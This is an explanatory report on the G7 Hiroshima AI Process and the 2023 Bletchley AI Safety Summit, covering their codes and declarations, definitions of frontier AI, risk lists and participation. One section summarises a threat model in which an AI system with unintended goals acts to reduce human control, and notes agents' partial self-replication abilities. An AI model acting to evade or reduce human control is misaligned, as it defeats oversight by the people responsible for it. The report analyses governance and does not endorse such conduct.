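# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the 2023 AI Safety Summit as forums for governing frontier AI

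## How the two forums began in 2023

In 2023 two groups of governments tried to agree on how to handle the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, opened the Hiroshima AI Process ("the Hiroshima Process") in May. On 30 October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct ("the Code") for the organisations that build such models. Two days later Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI and the need to work on them together.

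Both forums followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, in November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) defines as systems that create new content, such as text, images or video, usually in response to a prompt. It is built on a foundation model, which is trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. The G7 used the term "advanced AI systems" for the most advanced systems, including foundation models and generative AI. The British hosts of the summit preferred "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some dangerous narrow ones, that match or exceed today's most advanced models.

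### The G7, its presidency and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also attends its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its statements are not legally binding. The presidency rotates among the members each year. Germany held it in 2022, Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025. The country holding it hosts and chairs the meetings, invites guests and has the most say over the agenda. For example, three Japanese ministers chaired the digital ministers' meeting in April 2023 and invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine, according to the ministers' declaration (G7, 2023).

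A G7 presidency can also start an initiative that continues after its year ends. Wyckoff (2023) traces the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to an idea of the Canadian and French leaders during their presidencies in 2018 and 2019. GPAI supports the responsible adoption of AI and had 29 members by mid-2023.

The G7 relies for research and drafting on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich states that gathers data and writes standards. According to the OECD (2024), its 2019 Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the larger G20 group of economies based its own AI principles on it. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had also adhered to the Recommendation. The G7 ministers said that a discussion the G7 began in 2016 had helped prepare the way for it. When generative AI arrived, the G7 therefore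 already had principles to build on and an organisation that could run a survey for it.

### April to September: two plans take shape

Generative AI was a small item on Japan's agenda at first. The digital ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April, and The Japan Times (2023) named smooth cross-border data flows as one of Japan's key goals for the meeting. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists six themes. The section on AI makes up ten of the 59 paragraphs in the ministers' declaration, and only paragraph 47 covers generative AI. In it, the ministers planned further talks and suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics.

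Three weeks later the heads of government met in Hiroshima. Over a working lunch on 19 May they agreed that ministers should discuss generative AI promptly and report within the year, as Japan's Cabinet Office recounts in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). In their communiqué, dated 20 May, the leaders named the work the Hiroshima AI process and told ministers to set it up through a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The communiqué's suggested topics are the five from Takasaki in almost the same words, so the ministers had in effect written the agenda. The leaders added a deadline and their authority. In the same week Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also urged the US Congress to impose new rules on AI, as RTÉ noted in its report of the leaders' call.

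Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had sat at the table in Hiroshima. In June he announced that his country would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. On 4 September his government published five objectives for it, which the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
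2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models' capabilities and new standards;
5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

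On 7 September, three days after Britain published this list, the G7's digital ministers met by video. They had a report that the OECD had drafted over the summer from a questionnaire to G7 members. The ministers' statement (G7, 2023) lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety among the members' key concerns. The benefits they hoped for included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

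A speaker in Canada's Parliament gave part of the ranking on 25 October, saying that disinformation worried the ministers most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). In other remarks on the same site, the speaker named copyright and exaggerated bias among the top risks. This ranking is second-hand and based on a handful of governments' answers to a questionnaire. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) calls the results a snapshot of trends in the first half of 2023. Still, the ranking is a fair guide to where the Hiroshima Process started. The governments worried mainly about what chatbots and image generators were already doing to news, personal data and authors' rights, whereas Britain had started with frontier models and what they might soon be able to do.

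The ministers also set out a four-part plan: the OECD report; guiding principles for everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI; a code of conduct for developers; and joint projects, such as detecting AI-made disinformation. They put the code first, calling it "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", and attached ten draft principles for it.

### Nine days in the autumn

Most of the two forums' best-known texts appeared between 25 October and 2 November. Britain published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October, and Sunak gave a speech on the subject the next day. On 27 October his government issued an overview of safety practices for developers. The same day, with Britain's encouragement, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their own safety policies.

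Then came the G7's turn. In their statement of 30 October the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles for developers together with the Code, and called on developers to commit to applying it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. Shortened to a line each, they are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent testing.
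2. After release, look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and deal with them.
3. Report publicly what a system can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
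7. Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance by watermarks, where the technology allows.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks and to measures that reduce them.
9. Give priority to systems that address great problems such as the climate crisis, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
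11. Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first ten principles follow the September draft point by point. The eleventh is new and addresses copyright and data protection, which the ministers had promised to keep considering. The first principle concerned safety measures before deployment in the September draft, but the October version covers the whole development of a system and the time after its release. The fourth now includes incident reporting. The G7 also became more cautious about standards. The draft called on developers to advance "alignment" with recognised standards, while the final text calls on them to adopt such standards only "where appropriate". The Code's first action also lists risks for developers to test for, including weapons, self-copying models, bias and disinformation. Part of the Code's content comes from promises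 that companies made at the White House in July.

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the two-day summit, which opened on 1 November. On the first day, participants held roundtables on the kinds of risk and who should do what about them, and the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, leaders and their deputies met with AI developers and some civil society representatives. All the countries present welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on state testing of frontier AI. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models.

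A week later, the British government reported the results in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ministers listed the declaration, the discussion paper and the scientific report under the first two objectives, and the companies' policies, the testing plan and the institute under the next two. For the fifth, they mostly cited funding, including £80 million that Britain and its partners had put together for AI in developing countries. The update also announced a small virtual summit within six months, co-hosted by South Korea, and a full summit in France a year after the first.

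The G7's October texts covered only developers. The leaders had told ministers to finish a Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of the year, and the G7 completed it in December. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the framework's main components as the Code and a set of guiding principles for "all AI actors", including those who deploy and use AI.

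### What kind of text each one is

| Date in 2023 | Text | Who issued it | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Takasaki declaration | G7 digital ministers | G7 governments | Political statement |
| 20 May | Hiroshima communiqué | G7 leaders | On generative AI, their own ministers | Political instruction with a deadline |
| 7 September | Ministers' statement | G7 digital ministers | G7 leaders and the ministers themselves | Political promise to draft principles and a code |
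| 30 October | Guiding principles and the Code | G7 leaders | Organisations developing advanced AI systems | Voluntary guidance |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Chiefly the governments that agreed it | Political commitment, no legal duty |
| 2 November | Chair's summary | Britain, as chair | Participants and the public | A record by the host |
| 2 November | Testing statement | Britain, as chair, with a smaller group | The states and companies in that group | Voluntary commitment |
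| December | Comprehensive Policy Framework | G7 | All AI actors | Voluntary guidance |

None of these texts lets anyone go to court, yet they differ in what a reader can infer from them.

When states agree on a declaration, each accepts its wording, so if a government later acts against it, others can cite text that government approved. But a declaration can go no further than its most reluctant participant will accept, and the Bletchley Declaration had to suit both the United States and China.

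Participants do not have to agree to each line of a chair's statement. The host writes its own account of the discussion, so the text can be bolder, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone else accepted. Britain's summary includes a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. It also includes the view of "multiple participants" that voluntary commitments would in due course need a basis in law or regulation. Neither passage names a state, and Britain describes some of the summary's themes as UK priorities "beyond its role as Chair". The wording on who supported each point therefore matters. Britain wrote that "all countries in attendance" welcomed the scientific report, but that only "a number of countries", together with companies, agreed to the testing.

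Seven governments and the European Union endorsed the Code, but it relies on developers, who were not parties to it, to carry out its eleven actions. The G7 called the Code "voluntary guidance" for use while governments "develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each jurisdiction free to apply the actions in its own way. The wording varies from "should" to "are encouraged to", and in places the text says that organisations "commit" to things, although none had signed anything as of 30 October. The G7 also promised to work on tools for monitoring what companies did, which led to the OECD's reporting questionnaire of 2025.

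### Why two forums, and how they referred to each other

Britain, a G7 member, helped to write the Code while preparing its own summit. Why it wanted both is partly a matter of inference, but the choice of partners explains a good deal. In September the G7 ministers had called for cooperation with "like-minded partners", and the Hiroshima communiqué tied AI governance to shared democratic values. Those terms excluded China, one of the main developers of AI. At Bletchley, many participants agreed that the risks of frontier AI required them to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with those who might have different interests, which the UK Government could not have done inside the G7.

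The two formats also suited different work. A G7 working group can spend months negotiating a detailed text among eight parties that know each other well. A two-day meeting of 150 people cannot do this, but it can bring ministers and the heads of AI companies together and obtain promises from both. National standing probably also mattered. Japan used its presidency to name the process after Hiroshima, and British ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

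The G7 and the British hosts publicly supported each other's efforts. The G7 leaders ended their statement of 30 October by looking forward to the British summit. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK and other countries welcomed the Hiroshima Process, and participants "set out an expectation" that the principles and the Code would form a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI, on which they hoped to build. This is the closest documented link between the two forums, but it is a loose one, because the host's summary does not record how many participants shared the expectation or whether China was among them. The summary also includes praise for the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's planned treaty and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and describes the UNESCO recommendation as having the widest international reach.

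## What "frontier AI" means and which risks were put first

In 2023, the summit's British hosts and the G7 had much the same models in mind but gave them different names. The wording affects which models and firms each set of promises covers. The two forums also differed over which risks to address first.

### Two definitions without a number

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, uses "frontier AI" to mean "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The term also covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks. The G7's Code instead refers to "advanced AI systems", which it defines only as the "most advanced" systems, giving foundation models and generative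 AI as examples.

The word "today's" can mean two things. If it means 1 November 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that participants treated as the state of the art, and every later model that meets it counts as frontier AI, however ordinary it becomes. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises with each new leading model and the group stays small. The British government evidently meant the second. Its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), mentions work to establish where the frontier "currently is and where it may advance to in the future", and a diagram in its discussion paper of 25 October 2023, *Frontier AI*, places "sub-frontier foundation models" outside the summit's scope.

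To apply the definition, someone has to judge whether one model matches another, and in 2023 there was no accepted way to do so. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a companion paper by government scientists, acknowledged that there were not yet universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics. It also said that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". This makes little sense under the published wording, since the most advanced models at any time match themselves. The scientists seem to have had an absolute standard in mind as well as a relative one.

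The scope of the G7's wording also changes over time, because "most advanced" is a comparison. The wording gives developers even less guidance, since the G7 named no level of ability to compare with. It is wider in that it covers systems as well as models. A system can combine a model with other software, such as a program that lets the model browse the web and carry out a plan step by step.

### Laws that count computation

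Neither text sets a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the rules. In contrast, California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis lists excluding foundation models below the threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

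The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model belongs in this class if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. To capture such models, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the relevant capabilities. The Commission may change this threshold to keep up with the state of the art, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and may recommend changes, as the National Law Review notes.

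With a fixed computation threshold, developers know in advance whether a rule will apply, but the threshold goes out of date. The British discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the computation needed for the same performance each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with only 10²⁵ operations a little over three years later, and the newer model would fall outside the Californian law. Developers also spend more on computation every year, so models well behind the leaders will eventually pass any fixed threshold. The Bletchley wording avoids both problems but leaves each firm to decide whether it is at the frontier.

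### Four hard cases

The frameworks differ on whether they cover a model trained only on genetic sequences that helps its users design viruses. The summit's scope included such a model, since the British diagram gives "AI models for bioengineering" as an example of dangerous narrow AI. The Declaration is less clear, because its phrase about matching today's most advanced models seems to apply to narrow systems too, and a sequence model cannot match GPT-4 at most things. The phrase is most sensibly read as requiring a narrow system to match the best models in the dangerous ability. The Code probably covers the model if it generates new sequences, and biological weapons appear in the first item on the Code's list of risks. SB 53 does not cover it, however much computation is used to train it, because the law requires broad training data and general output. An American executive order of October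 2023 instead set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

An open-weight model that led the field in 2023 and no longer does is a harder case to classify. Its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and alter it. If the frontier moves, the model drops out of the definition as soon as better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before. Users can cheaply fine-tune it to add abilities or remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the point about recall, according to the chairs' summaries of the first day in the UK Government's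 *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). There is a case for letting old models drop out, since societies may adapt to a given level of ability, and the European Commission gives this as one reason why its own class of models may change. But that adaptation has to be checked, which a definition that compares models only with one another cannot do. The Code is somewhat better here because it calls for developers to watch for misuse after release and keep their published reports up to date.

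A third case is a model that its developer uses only in-house, perhaps to speed up its own research. The Bletchley definition covers this model because it depends on ability, not release. The Code covers it in part. Developers should test throughout development and protect unreleased weights, but the G7 asked for public transparency reports only on "new significant releases". A company could therefore follow the Code and publish nothing about its most capable model. The EU Act has a similar gap because it regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research or prototyping before then, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. SB 53 applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, wording that does not depend on release.

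Many firms deploy a model that another company built, such as a bank that runs a customer assistant on one. The countries at Bletchley gave "all actors" a role in safety but assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to frontier developers. The Code is also for developers, though a bank that adds tools and fine-tuning has arguably developed a system of its own. SB 53 would not cover a bank that only deploys a model. Participants at the summit discussed safety testing at deployment because some risks depend on the setting, according to the UK Government's record in the chair's summary. The G7's December principles for all AI actors filled part of the gap, and the OECD's Reporting Framework later covered deployers as well.

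### The two lists of risks

The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier AI could cause harm through intentional misuse or loss of control, and names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. The first action in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct lists seven groups of risks for developers to consider "as appropriate" when they test.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, on frontier AI | The Code, action 1 |
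|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biotechnology | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Computer security | Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Control | Unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent | Models that copy themselves or train other models |
| Disinformation and democracy | Disinformation, which frontier AI may amplify | Threats to democratic values and human rights |
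| Bias and privacy | Only in an earlier paragraph, on AI in general | Societal risks and risks to individuals and communities |
| Health and physical safety | Not named | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with infrastructure |
| Spreading damage | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with no mechanism given | A chain reaction affecting a city, a field of activity or a community |
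| Misuse | Named as a cause of harm | No separate item, but part of the items on weapons and cyber |

The two forums' lists of risks overlap more than their reputations suggest. The G7 Code includes self-replication, a risk more readily associated with Bletchley, and the Bletchley Declaration includes disinformation, the G7 ministers' main worry. The lists differ mainly in emphasis. The G7 put bias and self-replication in one list without ranking them, while the governments at Bletchley called fairness, privacy and human rights "critically important" and then turned to the "particular safety risks" of the frontier. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) point out that nearly all the Declaration's general concerns had already appeared in earlier international texts, such as the OECD's Recommendation, but the paragraph on the frontier was new.

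Britain had planned an even narrower discussion. Its guide to the summit made misuse and loss of control the two main subjects. Britain left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international processes, and named the Hiroshima Process among the forums working on other risks. So the division of labour was deliberate, although the Declaration went beyond it by including disinformation.

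### What the fears rested on in October 2023

The discussion paper gives the fullest account of Britain's reasoning, although the government said it was not a statement of policy. It covers societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control, with long sections on bias and on jobs. It also explains why developers might do too little about these risks. As with pollution, much of the damage from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company that made it. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that stops to test may fall behind one that does not.

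The paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or a system might act to reduce human control. It would need to be disposed to do so, because of a malicious instruction or a goal its developers did not intend, and capable enough to succeed against countermeasures. The paper calls this second route controversial among experts.

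The evidence on specific abilities was uneven:

- **Cyberattacks.** AI had helped to create viruses that change to avoid detection, but the help to attackers was limited because models often gave wrong or useless answers.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Models could give some laboratory instructions and troubleshoot some experiments. No study had yet checked whether they helped more than a web search did. Frank reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were working on that comparison.
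- **Persuasion and disinformation.** In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with its view considerably more often. In another, people could tell the text of a large model from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.
- **Self-replication.** No system could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, though AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) managed some of the tasks involved. Agents of the time often got stuck in loops.

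The persuasion results were the most direct measurements of the four, and they concern a harm to which the G7 had also given high priority. Fears about weapons and self-replication rested mainly on what models might be able to do if the trend continued. All these findings come from models of 2023 or earlier and cannot be applied to those of 2026.

### The case for starting with the frontier

Britain never set out its argument as a list, but its papers and the Declaration contain four premises:

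1. Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody understands these models well enough to predict what they will be able to do.
3. The risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
4. Only a few companies build the models, so an agreement with those few could go a long way.

From these it would follow that governments should meet about frontier risks first, while other forums continue with the rest.

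Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the best-known objection to the premise about severity in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and called for global action on them. She then described a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was the harm to democracy when people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

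Harris used "existential" to describe the damage done to one person's life rather than the number of lives at stake. Her examples show why severity alone cannot determine which risks come first, even if a wrongful arrest is not as bad as a pandemic: harms like the arrest are happening now, and the pandemic may never come. Ranking the two also requires some idea of probability, and Britain had little to offer. The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk" but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. The government's scientists wrote much the same and added that many experts thought such a risk highly unlikely. Another British summary, in Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023), ranked digital harms such as cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images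 as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025.

The premise about poor understanding is well supported. The discussion paper explains that developers specify a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that even they cannot interpret. They can forecast a model's average performance fairly well but not which new abilities it will gain. This uncertainty is a good reason for research, and the summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. It is a weaker reason for putting frontier risks ahead of others, because the same paper reports that bias in these models is also hard to trace to its source, and governments can act sooner on harms that are already well understood. Participants in the roundtable on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, wanted governments to make better use of existing tools and to clarify how current rules on privacy,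 liability and intellectual property apply to AI.

Cross-border reach is a stronger reason for an international summit. A country can regulate its own health insurers and police, but it cannot by itself control a model that a foreign company releases online. Disinformation crosses borders just as easily. On the second day, participants described the risks to elections as "already materialising", according to another set of chairs' summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Cross-border reach therefore supports a summit on international harms, including present ones, and the countries at Bletchley were right to add disinformation to the British plan.

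Only a few companies were building frontier models in 2023, so governments could meet with most of them. They could not have done the same with the thousands of firms that use AI to screen job applicants or detect fraud. But relying on a few companies also gives those companies influence. Frank reports that many in civil society saw the summit's narrow scope as a capture of AI safety by corporate interests, a concern that also motivated an open letter from civil society groups. The government's own scientists warned that many of the people predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it. That small group of companies could also grow, since participants in the roundtable on international cooperation expected many more countries to host frontier systems within years, partly through open-source models. Governments that accept this forecast have reason to reach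 agreement early, but also to avoid building the whole arrangement around a few firms.

Britain replied to its critics that governments can address both frontier risks and existing harms. According to the chair's summary, participants said the two efforts are "not mutually exclusive", and many wanted to pursue them simultaneously. Some research serves both purposes. The discussion paper treats a discriminatory model as an alignment problem because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend, so better methods of controlling models should help with bias too.

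The reply is correct but incomplete, because ministers' time is limited. Of the four first-day roundtables on risks, three dealt with misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered all of AI's possible effects on society. A summit can reasonably specialise in this way if other forums cover what it leaves out. Britain was relying partly on the Hiroshima Process to deal with bias, privacy and copyright. The Process's Code included guidance for developers on all three, but they did not have to follow it.

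## Who took part and who did not

Seven governments and the EU endorsed the Code, while 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Membership affects what a group can agree on and whose interests its texts reflect. A *club forum* has few members with similar views, so they can more easily negotiate details and share sensitive information. A *broad forum* has many members with differing views, and its agreements cover more of the world but usually commit each participant to less.

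Natorski (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He adopts a definition of multilateralism in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles. In practice, this involves inclusive, regular talks that do not discriminate among states. He contrasts it with "minilateral" groups, coalitions of the willing and concerts of a few powers. By that standard, Bletchley was broader than the G7 but not fully multilateral, because Britain chose the guests and about 165 UN members were not among them.

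| Group or text | States | Companies | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, which issued the Code | 7 and the EU | None | Club |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU at first; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None | Broad, by invitation |
| Testing statement | 10 and the EU | 10, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately | Club of states and companies |
| Hiroshima Process Friends Group, August 2026 | 69 and the EU | None; a separate Partners Community had 52 organisations by October 2026 | Broad, for supporters of the Process |

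The Declaration's 28 countries are home to more than half the world's people, mostly because China and India are among them. Three of the countries are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two are in Latin America (Brazil and Chile).

### From 28 countries to ten

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the 2 November statement on government testing of new models, lists only the seven G7 states, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. Eighteen countries from the first day are missing: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain were still represented, as members of the EU. The list includes no country from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

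So the smaller group was essentially the G7 with three guests. Neither of the stated grounds for cooperation fully explains its membership. Sunak called the members "like-minded", but the group left out Switzerland and Ukraine, which are not adversaries of the G7. The statement also mentions "relevant capabilities" as a basis for working together, but the group left out the United Arab Emirates, which had released Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model, that September. The public record does not show which of the eighteen declined and which never received an offer.

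Well-informed observers confused the broad group of governments that agreed on AI's risks with the smaller group that agreed on testing. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) credited 28 governments, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, with the commitment on testing. Cuéllar was then head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with a seat in the closed final session. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* gave the number as 27. Both figures wrongly suggest that the summit produced a broad agreement to act.

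Accounts of China's participation on the second day differ. Reuters first reported that the day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. A day later, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. He had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and Britain declined to comment. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, places Wu in the closed-door leaders' meetings, which may be the same event. Either way, China was at Bletchley for at least part of the second day and was not a party to that day's main agreement.

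### The invitation to China

British ministers gave two reasons for inviting China. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that any serious plan for AI had to include an attempt to involve every leading AI power. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded a leading AI nation, HuffPost UK reported. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) added that China had already written detailed rules for emerging technologies and had used AI tools in ways that illustrated some of the risks.

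Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She said that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, The Independent reported. The invitation had been awkward for Sunak from the start. In the week before Cleverly confirmed it, HuffPost UK noted, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Other lawmakers asked whether China should attend meetings about sensitive technology.

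Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, responded to the worry about technology in City AM's *UK minister*. He said that the summit was about safety, and that Britain would not want to share innovations in AI "with anybody but our allies". The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because a country that wants to know whether a model can help design a weapon has to learn something about what the model can do, and testers may need to see unreleased systems. The two-list structure dealt with this by excluding China from the arrangement where access mattered most.

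Truss's point about compliance is weak when applied to the Declaration, which contains almost nothing specific enough to break. It would have been much stronger applied to a testing agreement. Her other point, that China wanted AI for different purposes, is harder to answer, because two governments can both fear losing control of a model and still disagree completely about using AI to watch their citizens.

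China's government agreed in writing that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to continue cooperating through future summits. It also joined the other countries in backing the scientific report. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that every country had promised to nominate experts for it. These commitments gave later talks a text to start from and gave Chinese scientists an official way to contribute to the report.

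The summit did not bring China into government testing, and the Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why. It also did not settle the dispute over computer chips, and the Declaration does not mention export controls. Shortly before the summit, the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips. Chatham House notes that Xi Jinping launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative a day later. The initiative called for cooperation and opposed barriers and unilateral coercive measures.

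On 2 November Sunak said that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had predicted that China would never agree "were wrong". China's agreement to the Declaration disproved the prediction but did not answer Truss's complaint, which was about what China would do afterwards. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned whether the agreement was new, since UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The comparison is weakened by the absence of the United States, which rejoined UNESCO only in July 2023, and by the recommendation's date, a year before ChatGPT was released.

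### Companies in talks about their own oversight

The main argument for inviting AI companies was that governments needed access to the models to check them, and the companies controlled that access. In his October speech, Sunak said that only the developers had been testing their models, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said the companies had already given Britain privileged access. He also argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the developers themselves were warning of them.

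The testing statement from the summit's second day lists the cooperating companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, a French firm, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, were not among the seven companies that had published safety policies the week before. Alibaba and Tencent, two large Chinese developers, were on the summit's guest list but do not appear in the statement.

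The companies' seats in the talks added to critics' worry about corporate capture. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, said the government was letting businesses that profit from AI set its agenda. Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, attended on the second day and praised the commitments to test models before release. According to Axios, she also warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

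Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates, but that does not justify giving developers a say in the rules. Governments can decide which risks are unacceptable without their help. The Bletchley summit did not keep access and rule-making separate. According to Cuéllar, the heads of frontier laboratories and large technology companies sat in the closed final session, where one question was how to define the level of capability or complexity at which a model becomes dangerous. Their answers could affect which of their own products would face scrutiny.

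There is some evidence that the companies did not fully capture the summit. The UK Government's chair's summary records suggestions that no developer would be likely to welcome, such as government testing early in a training run and official limits on how often a model may fail. But the participants left these ideas for later summits, and without minutes of the session, outsiders cannot tell who argued for the delay.

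### Who objected to being left out

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes it at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Three British groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 unions have 5.5 million members; and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Privacy International and the main American and international union federations also signed.

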